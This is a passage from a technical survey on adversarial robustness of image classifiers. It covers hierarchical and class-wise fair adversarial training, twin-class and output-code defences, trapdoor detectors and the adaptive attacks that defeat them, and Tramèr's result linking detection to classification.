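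The same experiment tested a hierarchical loss, which was meant to prevent severe mistakes by adding cross-entropy on the coarse classes to the usual loss during adversarial training. The share of images kept in the correct coarse class rose from 77.97% to 81.12% under the stronger of two untargeted attacks, but fell from 77.44% to 22.34% under the targeted attack. The loss had made severe mistakes much easier to cause with a targeted attack, although the untargeted results suggested that it helped prevent them.

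HAR gave no protection without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the targeted attack succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-100, an attack on the whole system left 3.3% of images in the correct coarse class, but an attack on the coarse network alone left none.

None of these robustness results comes from using a hierarchical loss or soft labels without adversarial training, so they don't show whether either could protect a network on its own. That is unlikely, given that HAR failed and that cost-weighted training on clean images left the robust cost unchanged in the earlier MNIST experiment.

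### Learning broad categories first

*A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) used the tree in both attack and defence on iNaturalist-H, a version of the species dataset. Its three attacks change the loss that PGD raises. The first considers only wrong classes within a chosen distance of the true class, and the second considers only those at least that far away. The third, which groups species under a shared ancestor and tries to change the predicted group, caused the most severe mistakes but succeeded least often.

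With a wide enough limit, the first attack lowered accuracy by up to 0.09 points more than ordinary PGD, even though it ignored the most distant classes. Ordinary PGD had evidently missed a few adversarial examples.

Their defence is a curriculum in which the network first learns to separate the broadest categories under adversarial training. When a category splits, each child starts with the parent's final-layer weights, and training continues down to the species. According to the paper's summary, this raised robust accuracy by 1.85 percentage points and lowered the average severity of mistakes by 0.17. But the paper's figures for the three attacks show gains of 1.45, 1.72 and 1.91 points, which average 1.69.

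These gains start from a very low base. Under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255, accuracy on the validation images rose from 4.31% to 6.07%, and the average severity of mistakes fell from 3.71 to 3.49. Additional mild mistakes can't explain the lower average, because the number of mistakes also fell. Averaged over all images, with correct classifications counted as zero, severity dropped from about 3.55 to 3.28.

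The improvement also held under a version of AutoAttack aimed at groups of species, with 7.08% accuracy with the curriculum and 4.97% without it. Training with the curriculum used more attack steps per image in the main comparison, but accuracy still rose from 11.07% to 12.15% in a test with equal settings at 4/255. The curriculum is therefore the best evidence that a tree can reduce both the number and the severity of induced mistakes, though the trained network still misclassifies more than nine in ten attacked images at 8/255.

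### Do robust networks group classes as people do?

Adversarial training may lead a network to group related classes even when it isn't given a class hierarchy. In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) removed the non-linear parts of trained networks, which reduces each network to a single matrix with one list of weights per class. They compared these lists by cosine similarity. In adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the similarity was close to 1 between two animals or two vehicles and close to −1 between an animal and a vehicle. Ordinary networks showed no such clear pattern. The internal features of the complete networks also clustered more clearly after adversarial training.

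The errors caused by attacks followed the same grouping. Untargeted PGD often made the classifier mistake one animal for another, but almost never a vehicle for an animal. Errors between the two groups are easier to cause than this suggests. The targeted attack by Ma and colleagues caused them on roughly a quarter of CIFAR-10 images, for a network trained in much the same way.

Bai and colleagues then strengthened the clustering with a penalty that pulls each class's output towards the average for its coarse class. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.58% to 47.21% at the best point in training and from 41.90% to 43.21% at the end. The larger gain at the end suggests that the penalty works partly by reducing robust overfitting.

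*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether robust networks assign images to the same categories as people. The study used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two of four robust ImageNet networks gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

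Each network agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to target it, while the majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four networks had to average 50%, because each picture targeted two networks, and whichever label a person picked, one of the two agreed and the other didn't. An individual network could still have stood out, but none did. In a simulation, a network whose predictions matched human judgements scored about 86%.

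Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer measure of the general gap between networks and people. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy were no closer to people. Because all of these networks were robust, the comparison doesn't show whether adversarial training brings a network closer to human judgements than ordinary training does.

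The two studies don't conflict. Bai and colleagues measured which classes a network represents as similar, while Reznik and colleagues measured where the boundaries between classes lie. Reznik and colleagues' pictures also lay outside the region that adversarial training protects, because they weren't small changes to real photographs. A network can represent lions as more like dogs than like cars and still label a picture "race car" when people see a lion. In 576 of the 1,008 pictures, the choice was between an animal and a vehicle, and for every one of these, one robust network favoured the animal and another favoured the vehicle.

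## Can robustness be spread evenly across classes?

Adversarial training protects some classes far better than others, even when every class has the same number of training images. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 71.9% on ships and 21.2% on cats. An attacker who can choose which pictures to alter will choose cats, so average robust accuracy overstates how safe such a network is. Several training methods can raise accuracy on the weakest class by ten points or more, but they usually lower accuracy on other classes.

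Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared ordinary and adversarial training class by class on CIFAR-10. The table shows their two hardest and two easiest classes, with PGD at 8/255 as the attack. The ordinary network's robust accuracy was zero on all four.

| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
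|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 59.2% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 65.7% |

Adversarial training widened the gap in clean error between cats and cars from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points, though the error on cats stayed about six times the error on cars. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) also found that adversarial training widened existing gaps in clean accuracy between classes on ImageNet.

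Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found that accuracy varied from class to class in nearly the same way across different architectures, and that changing the optimiser or the learning rate made almost no difference to this pattern. They suspect that the cause lies in the images, because cats and dogs share many features.

### Why the harder class loses

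The wider gap might only be a side effect of lower average accuracy. To test this, Xu and colleagues analysed a model with two Gaussian classes. The easy class is centred on −θ and the hard class on θ, where every coordinate of θ equals η. The hard class's standard deviation is *K* times the easy class's. The best linear classifier adds up the coordinates and compares the sum with a threshold, so training only has to choose the threshold.

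An attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε moves every coordinate by ε towards the other class. Adversarial training therefore produces the threshold that would suit clean data centred on ±(η − ε). Xu and colleagues proved that this threshold always lies closer to the hard class than the one from ordinary training, so clean error rises on the hard class and falls on the easy one.

Here is a case with one dimension, centres at −2 and 2, standard deviations of 1 and 2, and ε = 1:

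| Training | Threshold | Clean error, easy and hard | Error under attack, easy and hard | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.34 | 4.8% and 12.1% | 25.5% and 25.1% | 25.3% |
| Adversarial | 0.24 | 1.3% and 18.9% | 10.8% and 35.2% | 23.0% |

The easy class is tightly packed, so moving the threshold away from it saves more points in that class than it loses in the hard one. The average error under attack falls by 2.3 percentage points, while the hard class's error rises by 10. No threshold in this example brings both errors below 25%, so protecting both classes equally means accepting the higher average error.

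The model only partly describes real networks. It predicts that clean error on the easy class will fall, but on cars it rose from 1.8% to 6.1%. Adversarial training also made all four classes in the first table more robust than ordinary training did. Unlike the model's classifier, which can only move its threshold, a network can learn new features.

### Changing weights and budgets

Xu and colleagues' remedy, fair robust learning (FRL), follows TRADES in splitting robust error into clean error and boundary error (images classified correctly until an attacker alters them). FRL measures both for each class on held-out images during training. When a class does much worse than average, FRL gives its errors more weight in the loss, trains it with a larger perturbation budget (up to 16/255), or does both.

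Weights alone did not work well on boundary errors. When the team gave more weight to the boundary error on deer, that error fell but the clean error on deer rose. A larger training budget for deer reduced the boundary error without this side effect. Compared with Mądry's objective, weights and budgets together raised accuracy under PGD from 17.3% to 30.5% on the weakest class and from 43.6% to 47.3% on average. TRADES at its stronger setting had a higher average, 50.7%, but lower accuracy on its weakest class, 22.4%.

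Later methods choose the weights differently. Zhi and colleagues calculate the most damaging mix of classes within a set distance of an equal mix, then train on it. *WAT* (2023) focuses training on whichever class is currently worst, and shows how sensitive the results can be to the weights. Raising one class's weight from 0.05 to 0.15 improved worst-class robust accuracy by 23.1% and lowered the average by 0.09%, but raising it further to 0.25 lowered both.

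*DAFA* (2024) argues that a hard class gains more when training moves its boundary with similar classes than its boundary with distant ones. The similar classes then do worse, as dogs did when cost-sensitive training protected cats. Another option is to weight individual images by how easily an attack changes the model's prediction for them, whatever their class. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) did this and, compared with TRADES, raised robust accuracy on cats from 26.1% to 30.2% and clean accuracy on cats from 65.9% to 75.1%.

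### Penalising the confusion matrix

Class weighting depends on correctly identifying the weak classes. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, found that the weakest class on the training images may not be the weakest on the test images, and that reweighting can make this mismatch worse. They instead penalise the whole confusion matrix under attack.

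Their matrix has a column for each true class and zeros on the diagonal. Here is an invented one for three classes:

| Predicted class | True cat | True dog | True truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Truck | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total error | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The spectral norm of a matrix *C* is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, the maximum of ‖*Cv*‖/‖*v*‖. If *v* is 1 for cat and 0 for the other classes, *Cv* is the cat column, whose length is √(0.6² + 0.1²), or 0.61. The norm must therefore be at least as large as the length of every column. With *k* classes, a column's total is at most √*k* times its length, so

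worst-class error ≤ √*k* × spectral norm

A small norm thus rules out a very weak class. The norm of this matrix is 0.62. If all six errors were 0.2, the average error would still be 0.4, but the norm would fall to 0.4.

For ten classes, √*k* is 3.16, so the bound is loose. But in a million random ten-class matrices, Jin and colleagues found that the worst-class error never exceeded 1.16 times the norm. Trained networks don't produce random matrices, and training could also lower the norm by spreading a weak class's errors over more wrong classes without reducing their total.

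The norm's derivative shows which errors the penalty targets. In the example, labelling another 1% of cats as dogs raises the norm by about 0.0097, while labelling another 1% of dogs as cats raises it by only about 0.00002. The penalty therefore falls almost entirely on cats labelled "dog", and training can reduce the penalty by mislabelling fewer cats and more dogs.

Error counts have no useful gradient, so the method replaces each count with a smooth loss on the images in that cell. It multiplies that loss by the cell's effect on the norm and adds the result to the usual adversarial training loss. Two epochs of this training raised a TRADES network's AutoAttack accuracy from 23.20% to 36.30% on its weakest class and from 52.51% to 53.46% on average.

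Extra training alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because the method also worked when training from scratch. With a smaller network, it reached 33.80% on the weakest class and 49.92% on average, while TRADES reached 20.70% and 49.05%. On CIFAR-100, the best setting raised the weakest class from 1% to 4%, a difference of three test images, which is too few to show much.

### Sharper labels for harder classes

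*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) smooths the labels of different classes by different amounts. Hard classes get sharper labels, which push the network more strongly towards the right answer, and easy classes get softer ones.

In a first experiment, they moved 0.05 of the probability away from the true class for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones, instead of 0.2 for all. Under PGD, accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, and average accuracy rose slightly, from 52.12% to 52.36%.

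The full method takes its soft labels from a larger, adversarially trained teacher network. It divides the teacher's logits by a temperature τ before applying softmax. If the teacher gives a cat picture probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 at τ = 1, the label becomes 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at τ = 0.5, and 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at τ = 2. After each epoch, every class *j* gets a new temperature:

τⱼ ← τⱼ − 0.1 × (*R*ⱼ − *R̄*) / max over *i* of |*R*ᵢ − *R̄*|

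Here *R*ⱼ is the student network's loss on class *j*, and *R̄* is the average over classes. A class with above-average loss gets a lower temperature and so a sharper label. Clean and attacked images have separate temperatures, all between 0.5 and 5.

The choice of attack decides whether the average appears to rise or fall. These are the results for a ResNet-18 student, with and without the class temperatures:

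| Attack | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the weakest class |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.00% → 54.50% | 28.50% → 36.50% |
| AutoAttack | 51.25% → 50.25% | 25.50% → 31.00% |

Under the stronger attack, accuracy still improves on the weakest class but not on average. The same happened without a teacher. Under AutoAttack, adjusting the smoothing by class instead of applying it uniformly raised accuracy on the weakest class from 18.00% to 25.70%, but lowered average accuracy from 47.16% to 46.09%.

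### Who pays for the weakest class?

Evening out robustness could lower the strong classes by more than it raises the weak ones. This can be checked from the published averages. Every CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, so the total change across the ten classes is ten times the change in the average. The spectral penalty raised the TRADES network's average by 0.95 points, a total of 9.5, so the gains exceeded the losses. The weakest class gained at least 13.1 points, which means the other nine had a combined net loss of at least 3.6 points.

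The table repeats this calculation for other AutoAttack results. Weight perturbation, in the third row, means also training the network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights.

| Method | Average accuracy | Weakest class | Combined net loss of the other nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral penalty on TRADES | 52.51% → 53.46% | 23.20% → 36.30% | At least 3.6 points |
| FRL on TRADES | 52.51% → 49.97% | 23.20% → 35.40% | At least 37.6 points |
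| Spectral penalty on TRADES with weight perturbation | 56.18% → 54.65% | 25.80% → 37.00% | At least 26.5 points |
| Spectral penalty on a network trained with generated images | 63.34% → 62.98% | 35.10% → 38.60% | At least 7.1 points |
| Anti-bias labels | 51.25% → 50.25% | 25.50% → 31.00% | At least 15.5 points |
| Anti-bias labels with class weights and budgets | 51.25% → 49.17% | 25.50% → 35.00% | At least 30.3 points |

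The objection is right in five of the six cases. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off persists. A similar trade-off appears in fairness between groups of people. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) found that tighter limits on the gap between men and women lowered accuracy and worked partly by levelling down.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the attacker. In the third row, the weakest class gains eleven points while the other nine lose about three each on average. This helps against an attacker who can choose which class to attack, but is slightly worse against one who has to work with random images. Average robustness rises only in the first row, by less than a point, so these methods mostly redistribute robustness rather than increase it.

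Better training in general can help the weakest class as much as levelling does. The network trained with generated images had 35.10% accuracy on its weakest class before any levelling, almost the same as the levelled TRADES network, and its average accuracy was ten points higher. It was also a larger network, so the improvement can't be attributed to the images alone.

Small differences between the levelling methods mean little, because an accuracy of 30% measured on 1,000 images has a margin of error of nearly three points either way. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the weakest class scored 29.00% with DAFA, 29.50% with WAT and 31.00% with anti-bias labels. The averages differed more clearly, at 48.05%, 45.97% and 50.25% respectively, though only the anti-bias method used a teacher model.

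### An audit of 22 networks

In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) audited 17 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks from RobustBench without attacking them. Their score for each image is √(π/2) times the gap in probability between the true class and the most probable wrong class, or zero if the network misclassifies the image. They average the score within each class.

Cat was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks and dog in the other four. Car was the strongest in ten of the 17. The gap between a network's strongest and weakest classes ranged from 0.11 to 0.43. On ImageNet it ranged from 1.13 to 1.23, close to the maximum possible score of 1.25, and two networks had a class whose score rounded to 0.000. With 1,000 classes, some extreme scores are expected.

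The scores depend on how confident a network is, although Shah and colleagues describe them as certified. Dividing the logits by 2.7 changes no predicted labels, yet it lowered one network's average score from 0.465 to 0.330 and raised another's from 0.086 to 0.235. Comparisons between classes in one network are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons between networks. The CIFAR-10 networks with the smallest and largest gaps had almost the same robust accuracy on RobustBench, 73.66% and 72.91%. The one with the smallest gap simply had low scores on every class, and its weakest class scored 0.05, compared with 0.22 for the other network's weakest class.

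This also weakens the audit's finding that more robust networks are less even across classes. The gap in points tended to grow with robustness, but relative inequality fell. The nine most robust CIFAR-10 networks averaged 0.17 on the audit's version of the Gini coefficient, where zero means all classes score the same, and the other eight averaged 0.23. The coefficient was 0.45 for the least robust ImageNet network and 0.30 for the most robust.

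## Can attacks be steered into harmless or detectable errors?

Some defences are designed to control which error an attack causes, rather than to prevent errors altogether. The wrong answer may map back to the right class, trigger an alarm or cause the network to reject the image. These defences have performed well against attacks that push an image into whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. Most have failed against attackers who knew how the defence worked and targeted a wrong class it did not cover.

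### Twin classes

*Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (Lindqvist, 2020) describes a defence called Target Training, which gives every class a twin, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of ten. Each training image appears twice, for example once labelled "cat" and once labelled "cat twin". The copies are identical, so the network learns to give each label about half the probability. At test time, it adds the two probabilities to get the probability of "cat".

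The method targets attacks such as DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, which search for the smallest change that alters the label. With 20 outputs, the nearest different label is the twin, and reaching it takes almost no change. In one MNIST example, a 0 started with a probability of 0.508 for its own class and 0.492 for the twin, and ended with 0.500 for each.

A follow-up paper, *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (Lindqvist, 2021), reports 84.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and 86.6% under DeepFool. An ordinary network of the same small design had 84.3% clean accuracy and less than 9% under either attack. Lindqvist also tested other attacks. For FGSM and PGD, the second copy of each training image was an adversarial example. The table shows accuracy when the attack used the complete network and when it used a copy without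 the final step that adds the twins together.

| Attack | Using the complete network | Using the 20 separate outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 84.8% | 84.7% |
| DeepFool | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 21.3% | 84.2% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 72.0% | 72.1% |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 7.1% | 76.3% |

Lindqvist presents the right-hand column as an adaptive test, the only one in either paper. But with the final step removed, the attack cannot take into account that the twin counts as a correct answer, which is what an adaptive attack most needs to do. The PGD figure in that column equals the network's clean accuracy, so the attack did not reduce accuracy at all. PGD on the complete network reduced accuracy to 7.1%, below the undefended network's 10.9%. Lindqvist attributes this to the network's small size, but the same network scored 76.3% when the attack could target the twin.

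The two best results barely differ between the columns. Both attacks came from a different software library than the other three and probably used the 20 separate outputs each time.

The tests are also in doubt because a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack left an undefended MNIST network with 98.3% accuracy, whereas Carlini and Wagner's own version had reached the chosen class on every image. Lindqvist concluded that targeted attacks are weak and relied mainly on untargeted ones. But a targeted attack that aims for "dog" is not designed to stop at "cat twin". The 2020 paper had named targeted attacks as a possible way to defeat the defence and placed them outside its threat model.

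### Twins with adversarial training

DUCAT, a later defence with the same layout, has had a proper adaptive test. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) train the network to assign clean images mainly to their own class and attacked images mainly to its twin. They use soft labels, so a clean cat might have a target of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "cat twin", and an attacked cat the reverse. When they used targets of 1 and 0 instead, the network did very well under PGD, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack.

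With soft labels, DUCAT seemed to improve both accuracy and robustness. Compared with Mądry's objective, it raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%.

However, AutoAttack looks for any label other than the true one, and the twin satisfies that condition. If *y*′ is the twin of the true class *y*, a real error requires

max over *i* ∉ {*y*, *y*′} of *z*ᵢ > max(*z*_y, *z*_y′)

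Suppose the logits are 3 for cat, 2.5 for its twin and 1 for dog. Raising the twin's logit by 1 changes the network's top label, but the final answer is still "cat", and "dog" is now further behind.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, therefore attack both labels together. Their loss is α times the cross-entropy for *y* plus 1 − α times the cross-entropy for *y*′, after rescaling the logits, with

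α = 1 / (1 + exp(−*c*(*z*_y − *z*_y′)))

The attack puts more effort into whichever of the two logits is currently higher, and the constant *c* controls how sharply it switches. These are accuracies at 8/255:

| Dataset and training | Without twins, AutoAttack | With twins, AutoAttack | With twins, DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry's objective | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
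| CIFAR-10, consistency training | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, Mądry's objective | 25.02% | 25.20% | 10.55% |

On the first network, DAWA did more damage in three steps than AutoAttack in its full run of about 4,900 steps. Adding twins appears to have made all four networks less robust than adversarial training alone did, probably because training no longer strongly encouraged the networks to assign attacked images to their original class.

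### Output codes

Output codes also try to map errors back to the right class. Each class gets a string of bits, the network predicts every bit separately, and the answer is the class with the closest string. Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami proposed this as a defence in 2019. Here is an invented code for three classes:

| Class | Code |
|---|---|
| Cat | 000000 |
| Dog | 111100 |
| Truck | 001111 |

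Any two of these strings differ in four places. If an attack flips one bit of "cat", the result is still closest to "cat". To get "dog", the attacker has to flip at least three of the four bits that separate the two classes. With an ordinary softmax output, the attacker only has to raise one logit far enough.

This protection would be strong if the bits failed independently, as they may when noise corrupts a radio signal. But all the bits depend on the same pixels, so an attacker can follow the gradient of their combined score to push several in the required direction at once. Using a separate network for each group of bits helps less than one might expect, because networks trained on the same images tend to share weaknesses.

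### Ensembles that disagree

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. If the networks make different mistakes, an image that fools one might not fool the rest. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, a 2019 paper by Tianyu Pang and co-authors, proposes training the networks to differ in their predictions for the wrong classes while agreeing on the right one.

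The method takes each ensemble member's wrong-class probabilities as a vector and scales it to length 1. It then rewards a large determinant of the matrix of cosine similarities between these vectors. With two members, the determinant is 1 − *s*², where *s* is the similarity between their vectors. If both members assign a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.70 for cat and 0.30 for dog, *s* is 1 and the determinant is 0. If the second member assigns the 0.30 to truck instead, *s* is 0 and the determinant reaches its maximum of 1.

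Disagreement between the members also evens out the ensemble's wrong-class probabilities. In the second case, dog and truck average 0.15 each, which widens the gap between cat and the next most likely class. But as with complement entropy, the reward depends only on the outputs for training images.

An attacker may not have to fool both members of the ensemble. Suppose an attack changes the first member's probabilities to 0.10 for cat and 0.90 for dog and leaves the second at 0.70 for cat and 0.30 for truck. The average is then 0.40 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0.15 for truck, so the ensemble predicts "dog".

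In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues got around thirteen defences, including output codes, diverse ensembles, and an ensemble whose members store numbers at different levels of precision. Lindqvist, reviewing these results, notes that ensemble defences have done no better than their best member, and links the output-code defence's apparent strength to numerical instability, a cause of gradient masking.

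### Decoys that set off an alarm

A trapdoor, or honeypot, is a weakness that the designer plants in a network in the hope that attacks will find it before they find a natural one. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, built a detector around this idea:

1. Choose a faint pattern for each class. On CIFAR-10, each pattern was five small squares, mixed into the picture at a strength of 10%. A pattern value of 220 would change a pixel value of 120 to 130.
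2. Train the network to give the pattern's class as its answer whenever the pattern is present, and to classify ordinary images correctly.
3. Record the average activity just before the softmax on images that contain the pattern. This is the trapdoor's signature.
4. For each new image, compare the network's activity with the signature for the predicted class. If the cosine similarity is too high, raise an alarm.

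When the model had a trapdoor for every class, the detector caught at least 94% of the adversarial examples from each of six attacks, including PGD and Carlini-Wagner, on four datasets. It falsely flagged 5% of clean images, and the model's accuracy on clean images fell by at most about one percentage point. Shan and colleagues also proved that a perturbation is likely to succeed as an attack if it produces activity inside the model that resembles the signature. They acknowledge that attackers need not use such a perturbation.

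In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) gave the attack a second goal of reducing the similarity to the signature. He measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random clean image, which is 0.5 for guessing. The defence's reported AUC was at least 0.97 against earlier attacks, but attacking with a weighted sum of the two goals reduced it to 0.46.

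An attack that optimises a weighted sum of misclassification and evading detection can waste its perturbation budget, for example by making an image evade detection by a wide margin while the classifier still labels it correctly. Carlini's improved attack works on one goal at a time. If the label is still correct, it takes a step towards misclassification, and if the label is wrong, it takes a step away from the signature used for detection. It also removes the part of each misclassification step that would affect detection.

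Suppose that, in two dimensions, moving along (2, 1) raises the classification loss fastest and moving along (−1, 1) reduces suspicion fastest. These directions partly conflict, so the attack moves along (1.5, 1.5) instead. This still raises the loss, but suspicion stays roughly the same because (1.5, 1.5) is at right angles to (−1, 1).

The attack reduced the detector's AUC to 0.02 within the original budget of 8/255. With its threshold set to flag 10% of clean images, the detector caught none of the adversarial examples. The attack took two and a half hours to develop. An attacker who doesn't know the signature can estimate it by making ordinary adversarial examples and averaging the classifier's internal activations on them, since the defence relies on those activations resembling the signature.

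Shan and colleagues responded to Carlini's attacks by comparing only a random 5% of the neurons, a selection the defender can keep changing, and by planting several trapdoors per class. On MNIST, the attacks had succeeded nearly 90% of the time when the attacker knew the signature. Random selection reduced the success rate to about 40%, while extra trapdoors helped only slightly. Carlini's paper did not analyse the amended defence.

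*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) soon overcame the remaining protection. The team, which included Carlini, developed the same approach further and describes the defence as including random neuron selection. On CIFAR-10, every targeted attack succeeded when the detector flagged 5% of clean images, and 92% still succeeded at 8/255 when it flagged half of them. The attack also reduced the accuracy of three other defences to zero while their detectors did worse than guessing.

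### Refusing to answer

A classifier can also decline to label an image, for example by assigning it to a rejection class ("none of these") trained on attacked images. But the network can learn to recognise the attack used in training without recognising others, as DUCAT's failed version with an absolute split shows. An attacker who knows about the rejection class has to raise a wrong class's logit above those of both the true class and the rejection class.

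Another way is to reject any image on which the network's confidence is low. David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele designed confidence-calibrated adversarial training for this purpose in 2020. It trains the network to become less confident as an image moves away from the original along an adversarial direction. The target for a perturbed image mixes the correct label with equal probabilities for all *k* classes:

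target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · (1/*k* for every class), with λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖/ε))^ρ

The exponent ρ sets how quickly confidence should fall as the perturbation grows. With ten classes and ρ = 1, a perturbation of half the budget gives a target of 0.55 for the true class and 0.05 for each of the others. At the full budget, the target is 0.10 for every class. This resembles label smoothing, except that the amount of smoothing depends on the size of the perturbation.

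This defence is meant to keep confidence low for perturbations beyond the training budget and for other kinds of change, so that a single threshold can reject attacks the network has never seen. Ordinary adversarial training does not train the network to lower its confidence outside the budget. An adaptive attack on this defence must maximise the confidence of a wrong class, because the threshold would reject a low-confidence misclassification.

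Designers can also train a separate detector against attacks that try to evade it. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) does this by applying a min-max objective like Mądry's to the detector. The training attacks include the one by Bryniarski and colleagues.

### Detection is about as hard as classification

A network can reject an attacked image without working out its true class. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that this gives rejection only a limited advantage over correct classification. The paper defines a detector as robust on an image up to distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within ε. Rejecting the clean image counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything isn't robust.

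From any such detector, one can build a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 and never has to reject:

1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within ε/2 for another image that it accepts, and return the label of that one.

Suppose an attacker changes an image of a cat by at most ε/2. If the detector rejects the result, the search in step 2 will find an accepted image, because the original is within range. That image is within ε/2 of the attacked image and so within ε of the original. Since the detector is robust up to ε and accepted the image, its label must be "cat". The same argument shows that a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many.

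The theorem shows that a strong claim about detection implies an equally strong claim about classification with unlimited computation at test time. The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The theorem doesn't prove that robust detectors are impossible or provide a practical classifier, because the search in step 2 is intractable for a deep network. Tramèr doubts that unlimited computation at test time would help much, because robust classifiers seemed to be limited more by data. Bartoldson and colleagues later found that more computation does help in training, but the construction uses extra computation only when it classifies an image.

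Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. The claimed robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 detector was at least 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with at least 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best classifier had 30%. An MNIST detector was claimed to be robust at a distance of 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit.

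Passing this check is weak evidence that a detector works. One detector, which adds noise to the image, had a reported 66% at 8/255. This was below the best classifier's 79% at 4/255, so it looked plausible. But Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the detector's detection rate to zero in 2020, as part of their attacks on thirteen defences.

### Detectors with a proof

A certified classifier can serve as a detector by rejecting any image whose label it cannot prove stable within 4/255. Even an attacker who knows how it works cannot get around it within the perturbation budget. Suppose the classifier certifies a clean picture of a cat as "cat", and an attacker changes the picture by 8/255 to produce an image certified as "dog". The image halfway between them is within 4/255 of both, so the classifier would have to label it both "cat" and "dog", which is impossible. The detector therefore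 never accepts a wrong label within 8/255 of that cat picture.

The certified results that Tramèr compared fit this relationship closely. The best classifier had 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a purpose-built detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the figures were 33% and 32%.

Applying the same rule to newer networks would give better detectors. Melis and colleagues certified 65.08% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, so rejecting every image without a certificate would give at least 65.08% robust accuracy with detection at 4/255. But the network's clean accuracy is 79.21%, so even without an attack, the rule would reject about 14% of the test set that the network now classifies correctly.
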